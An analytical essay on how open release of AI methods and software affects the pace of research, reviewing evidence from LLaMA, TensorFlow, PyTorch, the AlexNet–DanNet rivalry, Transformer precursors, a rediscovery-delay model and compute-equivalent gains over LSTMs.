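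The study concludes that opening advanced software can stimulate related research and development, but other events could also explain the increase. LLaMA came out in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT and a few weeks before GPT-4, when interest in language models was rising everywhere. Many researchers would have done more work on these models even without Meta's weights. Comparing these researchers with people in other branches of AI would not solve this problem, because ChatGPT drew attention to language models in particular. GitHub activity is also only a rough measure of research, since a month spent adapting code to a new model may leave more traces than an important idea.

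Companies also choose which models to open. The same study found that owners were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a new model if it beat the best open one by 10 points on a 100-point scale. For-profit organisations were less likely than others to open a model, though the largest technology companies were more willing than smaller firms. A simple comparison would therefore tend to set weaker open models against stronger closed ones, which could make openness look less useful than it is.

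*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) faces the same difficulty. It found that yields on long-term US government bonds moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, which suggests that investors expect different economic effects from them. But the open models were typically further from the frontier and more often came from China. The study checked several such differences and none explained the results consistently, although it may have missed another that mattered. In any case, bond prices reflect investors' beliefs about the whole economy, and investors may know little about how open weights affect research.

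We know more about what researchers do with open weights than about how much the weights speed up their work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) notes that open models are widely thought to benefit research, but that there is little empirical evidence on how. It identified more than 250 publications that had needed access to a model's weights and grouped the uses into seven kinds. Those projects could not have gone ahead in the same form with a model available only through a company's website. Without those weights, however, the researchers might have used another open model, trained a smaller one themselves or answered a different question, and a list of completed projects does not include the work they would have done instead.

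### Deep learning after 2012

Difference-in-differences is a way to separate the effect of an event from changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers measure the change in a group that the event affected and subtract the change in a group that it did not:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers cannot test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the event.

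Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, used 318,061 papers from AI conferences to compare papers on neural networks with other papers in the same field, before and after AlexNet's victory in 2012. They report relative increases in publications of 42 per cent for computer vision and 35 per cent for language research, but only about 4 to 6 per cent for the other four fields they studied.

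These figures are unreliable estimates of a causal effect. The two groups were already following different trends before 2012 in every field except classical AI, as Ochiai and Matsuo acknowledge. The event also affected the comparison group. Suppose a field produces 20 papers on neural networks and 80 on other methods each year, and ten researchers, each writing one paper a year, then switch to neural networks. The counts become 30 and 70, and the formula gives (30 − 20) − (70 − 80) = 20, twice the number who switched, although the field still produces 100 papers. The calculation also measures the popularity of deep learning as a subject, and it cannot separate the effect of publishing AlexNet from that of the discovery itself.

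Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, asked who benefited. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and also used the 2012 contest as the event. Their comparison group was better because it came from conferences on other subjects, such as software engineering, which deep learning had affected much less. They built a synthetic control by combining these conferences to closely match the AI conferences' earlier record. They then used the combination's later path to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the rise of deep learning.

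| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Public methods did not produce equal gains. Lower-ranked universities could read the AlexNet paper, download ImageNet and use free frameworks, yet they published fewer papers at these conferences than they otherwise would have, according to the estimate. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the gap to computing power. They analyzed the words used in the papers and found that large technology firms worked more on deep learning than either kind of university. Firms also had their own large datasets and could offer high salaries. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

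This limits how much open release can increase the number of contributors, because free papers and frameworks are less useful to researchers who cannot afford the GPUs to run experiments. But the study did not compare public methods with private ones. If the leading companies had kept deep learning to themselves, lower-ranked universities would probably have fallen further behind, since they would have lacked the methods as well as the computers. The losses were also much smaller than the gains at the top, even allowing for some papers that firms and elite universities wrote together, so the total amount of research grew even as it became more concentrated.

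### The TensorFlow launch

Daniel Rock's *Engineering value* (2022) studies a single event, Google's open release of TensorFlow in November 2015. Rock argues that the decision surprised most people outside the company, so firms that already employed people with AI skills had not hired them in anticipation of it. If those firms then gained value relative to others, the release might be the reason.

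Rock measured skills using more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn, where members list their jobs and abilities. He calculated how many AI skills the employees of each publicly traded company listed over time, and compared this with the company's market value. His models controlled for permanent differences between companies and for many other technical skills, so a company would not distort the result just because it was always worth more or employed many programmers of every kind.

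After TensorFlow's launch, people added AI skills to their profiles much more quickly. Rock's main estimate is that a company with suitable assets gained about 11 million dollars in market value for each extra 1 per cent of AI skills. His explanation is that many companies had data and possible uses for neural networks but too few people who could build them. TensorFlow made the skills easier to learn, so investors expected more people to acquire them, which made the companies' existing data and projects more valuable. Google would also have had another motive for the release, because a larger supply of trained engineers could hold down their wages.

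In one of several checks, Rock found that related technical skills did not show the same change at the time of the launch, so he was probably not just measuring a good year for technology companies. He also looked at companies whose employees did many tasks that machine learning might take over. Their value did not rise with the launch, so investors do not seem to have been rewarding every company with a possible use for AI.

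The size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. For companies with moderate to fairly high AI skill, the estimated gain was only about 3.3 million dollars per 1 per cent. In another version, it was about 14 billion dollars for companies that had deep-learning staff when TensorFlow came out. That is a very large sum for a free program with several free competitors, and some of it may reflect growing enthusiasm for AI. In March 2016, four months after the launch, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Such news could have raised the value of companies with AI staff in particular, and a comparison with other technical skills would not remove its effect.

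The skill records are also imperfect, since people write their own LinkedIn profiles and some may have added "deep learning" because employers had started to look for it. But of Rock's findings, the change in skills is probably the most relevant to AI research. If many people learned to train neural networks because of TensorFlow, its release increased the number who could contribute to the field, even if most of them worked on products.

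Rock found no corresponding rise in productivity. Between 2014 and 2017, changes in a company's AI skills did not explain changes in how much revenue it produced from its staff and other resources. He thinks investors were paying for gains they expected later. New technology often takes years to affect revenue, so this result does not show that TensorFlow failed to help. But it does mean that the rise in market value is evidence of what investors expected from the launch and can't be used to calculate how many months TensorFlow saved.

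### PyTorch's move to a foundation

PyTorch provides a cleaner experiment on a different question, the effect of who controls an open project. In September 2022 Meta unexpectedly handed control of PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied contributions to the code from April 2020 to September 2023. Anyone could use and modify PyTorch before and after the move, so they could isolate the effect of the change in control.

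The study followed 4,138 contributors, about a third of them from Meta. The most important comparison covered 964 people at 72 outside companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. After the move, participation by these companies rose about 25 per cent and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose at first, then fell sharply. Overall, the number of contributors rose only slightly.

Chip makers accounted for the increase among outside companies. To sell its chips to AI researchers, a chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on them, and that code is worth little anywhere else. While Meta controlled the project, it could have made later changes that favoured its own plans and wasted the chip maker's investment. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Companies that only used PyTorch to build products faced less of this risk and did not change their behaviour. To check whether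 something else had encouraged chip makers to contribute to frameworks, Yue and Nagle compared the change with contributors' behaviour at TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, and the result held.

The effect on PyTorch's total development was small. The 72 companies made only about 7 per cent of the changes in the study period, while Meta's staff made more than 70 per cent. If a 25 per cent rise in participation brought 25 per cent more changes, a fall of less than 3 per cent in Meta's contributions would cancel out the increase. These counts don't measure how useful the changes were, however. Mince, Dinh and colleagues found that many PyTorch functions failed or ran slowly on hardware other than Nvidia's, and code for other makers' chips could help with that problem.

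PyTorch was open throughout this experiment, so the results don't measure what researchers would have lost if it had been private. The experiment shows that a free licence alone may not persuade other companies to invest in a shared tool if a rival controls its future, which is a reason to think openness works better with neutral management. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, though he and Yue report that neither had a role in the research.

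### From citations and share prices to the pace of progress

None of these studies measures how soon the next advance arrived. Citations show whose work researchers mention, and share prices show what investors expect. Skills and code contributions are closer measures, because more trained people and better tools can speed up research. But we would also need to know how much each extra person or improvement speeds it up. For example, thousands of newcomers who use TensorFlow to sort customer emails might advance AI less than a few who design a better architecture.

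According to MIT Sloan, a newer paper co-written by Nagle estimates that users could save about 25 billion dollars a year by switching to open models wherever these are the better choice. Closed models account for about 80 per cent of use and cost six times as much as open ones on average. Researchers could spend their share of the savings on more experiments, but most users are not researchers.

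A more basic difficulty is that an open release can help everybody, including the comparison group. If TensorFlow made companies with AI staff 40 per cent faster at building neural networks and everyone else 30 per cent faster, a difference-in-differences estimate would be only 10 percentage points, leaving out the 30 per cent gain that everyone shared. This kind of study is therefore worse at detecting benefits that are widely shared. The effects of openness have been easier to measure in biology, in cases where some genes or laboratory mice were freely available and comparable ones were not.

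A better study of AI would measure time directly. Researchers could take papers of similar quality, with and without code, and record how long another group took to reproduce each result and then improve on it. The 2019 NeurIPS checklist could help address selection bias, because it probably persuaded some authors to share code who otherwise would not have. Comparing NeurIPS with similar conferences that had no such policy, before and after 2019, might show whether improvements began to come sooner.

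Even that study would estimate only the value of one more open paper in a field where most papers are already public. To estimate the effect of closing the whole field, researchers would need to observe groups working without public papers, code or frameworks, and no AI laboratory since 2012 has worked under those conditions.

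## Independent rediscovery: who else was close

An open release speeds up the field by at most the time another group would have needed to find and publish the same thing. If a rival was six months behind, keeping AlexNet or the Transformer private would have delayed everyone else by about six months.

### How often a discovery has a backup

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. In some of their examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently invented the electric railway. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

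The sociologist Robert Merton went further, with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that those made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered. Cavendish's secrecy did not stop the science, but it could delay it by decades. He found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

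Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often rediscovery happens, which lists of famous cases can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent reported that someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, separate teams independently solved the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. Clancy calculates that if a researcher drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being unpublished after 20 years.

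Promising ideas attract more people, though. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, the probability that nobody rediscovers an idea for 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy therefore expects others to find an idea soon if it looks important in advance, but not if its importance becomes clear only later. AlexNet and the Transformer each partly fit both cases. Many teams were trying to improve their ImageNet scores, but few thought a neural network would do it. Faster translation was also a common goal, though hardly anyone expected the Transformer to become the basis of chatbots.

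### When two discoveries count as the same

The main objection to this research is that people often decide afterwards that two discoveries were the same. *Science's Imagined Pasts* (Wilson, 2017) describes Augustine Brannigan's 1981 version of this objection. Brannigan argued that Gregor Mendel was studying hybrids as an alternative to evolution, that other students of hybrids cited him throughout, and that the biologists of 1900 used his results to explain inheritance within evolution. He was disputing the usual story, in which Mendel founded genetics in 1866, was forgotten, and was rediscovered three decades later. Brannigan also thought that claims of "simultaneous" discovery relied on a vague idea of what counted as simultaneous.

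The historian Thomas Kuhn had similar doubts about the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery. Whitty (2017), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes his view that the pioneers really produced separate experimental and conceptual pieces that soon went into the theory. Even the number of pioneers is debatable. Kuhn listed 12, while *Kuhn Revisited*, a talk at a history-of-science conference in July 2026, lists 20.

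In *2011*, a web page about his laboratory's work, Schmidhuber (2021) points out that Transformers with simplified, linear attention are formally equivalent to the "fast weight programmers" he developed in the early 1990s. The mathematics may be correct, but it doesn't mean that the Transformer was available in 1991, because nobody had used the older method to build a comparable translation system or language model. To judge how close a rival was, we need to check which parts of the later design it had and what its developers had done with them.

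### DanNet and AlexNet

The best candidate for an AlexNet substitute is DanNet, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. It is named after Dan Cireşan, who led the work. Schmidhuber lists four contest wins: Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011, then image segmentation and cancer detection in medical images in 2012. Hsu's history dates all four to 2011. In the traffic-sign contest, DanNet misread 0.56 per cent of the signs, while people misread 1.16 per cent.

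The table compares AlexNet with the networks in the Swiss group's February 2012 report, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber).

| | DanNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Convolutional, on GPUs | Convolutional, on GPUs |
| Operation between layers | Scaled tanh, a curve that flattens out | ReLU |
| Protection against memorising | Distorted copies of the images | Cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies, plus dropout |
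| Averaging | Up to 60 separate networks | Five networks, or seven in the entry that used extra training data |
| Largest training set | 939,564 Chinese characters | About 1.2 million photographs |
| Categories in that set | 3,755 | 1,000 |
| Input size | 48 × 48, greyscale | 224 × 224, colour |

The two groups used very similar methods. Both started from random weights and used ordinary backpropagation, at a time when many researchers thought deep networks needed to be trained without labels first. They also had similar error rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Cireşan and colleagues reached 11.21 per cent by averaging eight networks, and Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 11 per cent for a four-layer network.

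The Chinese character dataset had almost as many images as ImageNet and nearly four times as many categories, although historians often say that DanNet won on smaller datasets. Its images were much smaller, with 2,304 numbers per character compared with 150,528 per photograph in AlexNet, about 65 times as many. Photographs also vary more than characters on a plain background. Even so, the Swiss group could already train on almost a million images. One pass through the characters took 3.4 hours on its GPU system, and the researchers estimated that training without GPUs would have taken over a year.

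Schmidhuber argues that DanNet started the deep-learning revolution in computer vision and that the "similar" AlexNet came later. In his view, the only really important step was speeding up known methods with GPUs, which his group had done by February 2011. He says that ReLU and dropout helped but were not necessary for winning contests. He also complains that the AlexNet paper did not cite Kunihiko Fukushima's use of ReLU in 1969, or a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson that he regards as the origin of dropout.

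The Toronto group did cite DanNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their arrangement of two GPUs as "somewhat similar" to the Swiss network's columns, and mention Cireşan's work again when they discuss altering the training images. But the two groups disagree about what mattered. The Toronto group writes that it could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLU, and that AlexNet overfitted substantially without dropout. Hsu credits AlexNet with changing the field, because DanNet's victories had not. Neither account comes from a neutral source, because Schmidhuber ran the laboratory he praises and Hinton reviewed Hsu's text before publication.

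Schmidhuber's case is stronger than Hsu's on who first won contests with deep convolutional networks running on GPUs, but weaker on which work had more effect. Schmidhuber is also right that DanNet won without ReLU or dropout, but its contests used smaller images, and those wins don't show whether the same method would have worked on ImageNet.

DanNet's existence matters more than who deserves the credit when estimating the effect of keeping AlexNet private. The Swiss group had most of the method, and the ImageNet data had been available since 2010. But ImageNet was not among the contests DanNet entered in 2011 and 2012, all of which it won, according to Schmidhuber. If AlexNet had stayed private, the Swiss group or another neural-network laboratory would probably have produced a similar result on ImageNet within one to three years.

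### Three designs close to the Transformer

The Transformer had several near neighbours. The table shows which of its main features three earlier designs already had.

| Design | No recurrence | Attention within a sentence | Several calculations side by side | Attention in many layers | Writes translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, June 2016 | Yes | In one version | No | No | No |
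| Structured self-attention, March 2017 | No | Yes, to summarise it | Yes | No | No |
| Facebook's convolutional model, May 2017 | Yes | No | No | Yes, from output to input | Yes |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google built the decomposable attention model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model matches each word with the most relevant words in the other sentence, compares the matched pairs separately and adds up the results. Like the Transformer, it handles all the words at once. In one version, the words within each sentence first attend to one another. With about 580,000 weights, that version classified 86.8 per cent of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than a recurrent network with 3.4 million. But it had only one round of attention within each sentence and produced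 a label rather than text, so it was far from a translation system.

Researchers at IBM and in Montreal developed structured self-attention. Their model processes a sentence with a recurrent network, then uses attention to produce several summaries, each concentrating on different words. They added a penalty during training to stop the summaries from all focusing on the same part. Producing several summaries resembles the Transformer's eight parallel attention calculations, but this model only uses attention to summarise the sentence at the end, whereas a Transformer uses it in every layer to update every word. The model also trained slowly because it kept the recurrent network.

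Facebook's model was the closest competitor in translation. Published five weeks before the Transformer, it replaced recurrence with convolutions, so its training could run in parallel. It also marked the position of each word and let every decoder layer attend to the input sentence. It lacked attention among the words of the same sentence. Each convolution covers only a few neighbouring words, so information about distant words has to travel through several layers. The Transformer's base version beat it at German translation with less training computation.

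Not all of these designs were independent of the Transformer. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the decomposable model's four authors, later helped invent the Transformer, so the earlier model is better seen as a step in Google's own work. If Google had kept both models private, outsiders would still have had Facebook's fast translation system and a published example of attention within a sentence. They would only have needed to replace the system's convolutions with attention. It seems likely that someone would have done this within a year or so, though the missing step is easier to see in hindsight. In the meantime, researchers could have used Facebook's model, so the delay would have mattered less.

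### A simple model of the delay

We can put these judgements into a formula. Suppose that *n* groups are working on a problem and that each finds the idea at a constant yearly rate *r*, independently of the others. Together they find it at a rate of *nr*, so the average wait until the first one succeeds is:

expected delay = 1/(*nr*)

The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is exp(−*nrt*). With five groups (*n*) and a rate (*r*) of 0.2, the expected delay is 1/(5 × 0.2) = 1 year. The chance of waiting longer than a year is 37 per cent, and the chance of waiting longer than two is 14 per cent. This is the standard model of random arrivals, which Whitty says Ken Regan once jokingly proposed for mathematical discoveries.

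The table gives the expected delay in years for other values. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *n* or *r* for AlexNet or the Transformer.

| Groups (*n*) | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Doubling either number halves the delay. An extra group makes the most difference when there are few others. At a rate of 0.2, a second group cuts the expected delay by two and a half years, while a tenth cuts it by about three weeks. Clancy's figure of 2 to 3 per cent a year for typical ideas corresponds to a delay of 33 to 50 years, and 10 per cent to about 10 years. A delay of one year would therefore require much more intense competition for the idea than usual.

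The rate may rise over time. Suppose each of five groups starts at a rate of 0.1, and each group's rate rises by 0.1 every year because chips get cheaper and data more plentiful. The expected delay is then about 1.1 years, compared with 2 years at a constant rate. A rising rate is probably more realistic for AlexNet, which was possible only because GPUs had recently become fast enough.

It's also easy to set *n* too high, because only groups trying something like the right approach count, and before 2012 most computer-vision groups weren't. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. The prejudice wasn't universal, since the Swiss group presented DanNet at the field's leading conference in July 2012. But groups that share a mistaken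 belief tend to miss the same idea, so adding more of them doesn't raise the chance of rediscovery much.

For AlexNet, three groups at a rate of 0.2 might be reasonable, giving a delay of 20 months. For the Transformer, five groups at 0.3 would give a delay of eight months, because more groups were already working on attention and faster translation. Figures two or three times as large, or a half or a third as large, would also be defensible.

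### If the rivals had not been able to read one another

The strongest objection to using these numbers to measure openness is that the rivals were close because the field was open. Cireşan's group tested DanNet on CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky had helped to create, and Krizhevsky's group read Cireşan's papers. All three attention designs drew on the attention paper from Montreal. Their developers trained them on public data, and Facebook's team wrote its model in Torch, an open framework. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued more generally that scientists who are far apart can make the same discovery because they "are responding to much the same social and intellectual forces".

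Rediscovery is therefore good evidence about the effect of withholding one release, because rivals would still have had everything else. If the whole field had closed, both *n* and *r* would have fallen. Fewer groups would have had the data and software to try, and those that did would first have had to work out for themselves what, in reality, they learned from other people's papers. If, again as an illustration, *n* fell from five to two and *r* from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected delay would rise from one year to 1/(2 × 0.05) = 10 years. The smaller number of groups accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the lower rate for a factor of four.

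Even that understates the delay for most groups, because the formula gives only the time until the first group finds the idea. In an open field that group publishes it and everyone else can use it, but in a closed field each group has to find the idea itself, which takes 1/*r*, or 20 years, on average. Even at the original rate of 0.2, each group would wait an average of five years instead of one. The actual wait would be shorter, because ideas leak when people change jobs or customers study a product.

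Some discoveries appear on both sides of a real barrier. Whitty describes how Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow separately found one of the central theorems of computer science around 1971. The Bernoulli numbers, an important sequence in mathematics, appeared in print in Japan in 1712 and in Switzerland in 1713. But other results stayed on one side. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years. After the Cold War barriers fell, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

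The effect of ending open publication also depends on when it ends. If every group had stopped publishing at the start of 2012, AlexNet's rivals would still have had ImageNet, Krizhevsky's library, the 2011 papers on DanNet and decades of work on convolutional networks. They would mainly have lost the dropout paper, so their progress might not have slowed much. The Transformer's rivals would have lost the 2014 attention paper, the newer methods for training deep networks and most of their software, so a much longer delay is plausible for them.

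## Scaling experiments: how much computing the Transformer saved

A laboratory that never learned of the Transformer could still have improved its language models by training older networks on more chips. Researchers can measure how much more computation it would have needed by training both kinds of network and comparing them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

As a formula, the compute-equivalent gain at a given level of performance is:

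gain = computation needed with the old method ÷ computation needed with the new one

If a recurrent network takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach some score and a Transformer takes 2 × 10¹⁷, the Transformer's gain is a factor of 30.

Language models are normally scored by their loss. After each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If *p* is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if *p* is always 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

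Some improvements reduce computing by the same factor at every scale, while others save more as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical method that reduces computing by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 at 10²⁵. Anyone who tested such a method only on small networks would badly underestimate its savings at large scale.

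### LSTMs against Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computation for training language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments in which they put one older component back into a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million weights and measured how much more computation it needed.

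| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, an operation between layers | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The wave patterns of the 2017 paper | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

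The improvements saved even less computation in combination. Multiplying the separate estimates suggests that a modern Transformer should need 3.55 times less computation than one with 2017-style parts, but the measured reduction was 1.33 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. A group that had missed any one of these improvements would have lost little efficiency.

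Missing the Transformer would have cost far more. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, which has gates that control what its hidden state keeps and forgets. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same public web text, and tuned the step size separately for each design. The best results for each closely followed a curve of this form:

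loss = 1.9 + *A*/*C*ᵅ

*C* is the training computation, *A* is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means the loss falls faster as computation grows. If we set the losses of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal, the gain is proportional to *C* to the power of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, where *C* is the Transformer's computation. Every tenfold increase in that computation therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

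The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to larger training budgets gives an estimate of about 77 times as much computation for 2017 budgets and 352 times as much for 2023 budgets of 1.3 × 10²² operations.

The 2023 figure assumes that laboratories followed OpenAI researchers' 2020 advice, which put too much computation into bigger networks and too little into more data. DeepMind corrected the balance in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this cut the computation needed by another factor of 3.7. Including everything else they counted, the total gain by 2023 was a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of that gain.

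Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that if laboratories had invented nothing after the Transformer and only built bigger ones, statistics that use old networks as the baseline would still have shown methods improving every year. The 2017 paper therefore became more valuable as budgets grew, especially to the laboratories that could afford the largest runs.

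*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding that progress has favoured large scales as conclusive. That is fair for the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the gap clearly widened. The figures for 2017 and 2023 are less certain. Their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, and the 2023 computing budget is about 65,000 times that.

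### Other estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who produced the 22,000-fold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a much smaller gain for the Transformer. They collected published results for 231 language models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date. Adding a term for Transformers gave a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The paper's final conference version gives 9.6. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho's team with an estimate of 60, but this seems to be an older figure of 61 that Ho's team quotes, from a comparison with a 2014 translation network.

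The low figure is partly due to the formula, in which the Transformer can reduce the loss by a fixed percentage but cannot make it fall faster as computation grows. Gundlach's team found that the Transformer does make the loss fall faster. It is also hard to separate the benefit of the design from the benefit of size using published models, because the older networks were mostly small and the Transformers mostly large.

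Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a related problem. Laboratories choose how much computation and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes to data some of the gain that came from the methods. If they use less, it overstates the methods' contribution. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, loss responds far more strongly to extra data than Ho's fit implies, with an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.04. On that basis, Whitfill suggests as a first guess that the study overstated the overall rate of progress about ninefold, though the two sets of results could differ for other reasons. This correction applies to all methods together, so we cannot just divide the Transformer's gain by nine.

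In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate that the Transformer reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50. They ran experiments on other improvements, but took this range from the translation results in the 2017 paper. The base Transformer beat an ensemble of convolutional networks that had taken 23 times as much computation, and the big one matched an ensemble that had taken 52 times as much. But ensembles use a lot of extra computation to gain a little accuracy. The best single convolutional network took 2.9 times as much computation as the base Transformer and scored lower on German, so this comparison shows only that the gain was at least that large.

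Those convolutional networks also had attention, whereas Gundlach's LSTMs did not. Google's rivals already had convolutional networks with attention, so a gain of 77 overstates what they would have lost if Google had withheld only the Transformer paper. The LSTM is a better baseline for a group working without any of the attention research.

### From computation to years

None of these studies converts the gain into a delay, but we can do it roughly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models grew 4.1 times a year. At that rate, laboratories using the old method would make up a gain of *g* in:

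years = ln *g* / ln 4.1

For a gain of 77, this is 4.34/1.41, or about 3.1 years.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation results from 2017 | 20–50 | 2.1–2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets | Experiments, extrapolated | 77 | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | Experiments, extrapolated | 352 | 4.2 |

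The last two rows give a rough upper limit on the delay if nobody had found the Transformer or a substitute. Finding either one would have ended a laboratory's delay sooner. If rivals would have rediscovered the Transformer within about eight months, as the illustrative model of rediscovery suggested, their delay would have been well below this limit. In a closed field, the limit would apply separately to each laboratory that had not found the idea.

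The conversion uses logarithms, so a gain ten times too high or too low changes the answer by only 1.6 years. This tolerance is useful because the extrapolated gain is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

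The ceiling could be too high if the LSTMs tested were worse than LSTMs can be. The researchers used a single layer and found that two layers did worse at every size they tried, but nobody knows whether that would hold for networks a thousand times larger. They found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. Transformers have had years of such work, yet their users still got the balance between model size and training data wrong until 2022.

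Laboratories would also have improved their methods in other ways while they waited. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up from the same research group, examined a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible. If the contest's overall gain is a fair guide to progress since GPT-2 came out in 2019, methods improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year for a fixed model size. If LSTMs had also improved that fast, they would have made up a 77-fold gain in 2.3 years instead of 3.1.

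Other errors make the ceiling too low. The LSTMs in the experiment already used the best balance of size and data, so a like-for-like comparison at 2023 budgets should include the extra factor of 3.7. This raises the gain to about 1,300-fold and the delay to 5.1 years. Counting operations also leaves out the time that the Transformer saves by training in parallel, so an LSTM that needs 77 times as many operations would take more than 77 times as long to train on the same chips.

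The growth rate of 4.1 times a year is the weakest assumption. Companies bought so many chips partly because larger Transformers kept getting better, and they might have spent less on networks that improved more slowly. If computation had only doubled each year, a 77-fold gain would have taken 6.3 years to make up and a 352-fold gain 8.5 years. The ceiling therefore holds only if investors would have spent nearly as much without the Transformer.

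### How good the substitutes are

The LSTM of 2017 was not the last word in recurrent networks. Its main handicap was that it had to read one word after another, and researchers have since found several ways round this. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network with a very simple update:

*hₜ* = *Aₜhₜ₋₁* + *Bₜxₜ*

Each new state is the old state multiplied by something, plus a contribution from the new word. Two such steps in a row amount to one step of the same form:

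*h*₂ = *A*₂*A*₁*h*₀ + (*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *B*₂*x*₂)

The GPU can therefore merge neighbouring steps before their starting state has been computed, then keep merging the results. It processes 1,024 words in about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps.

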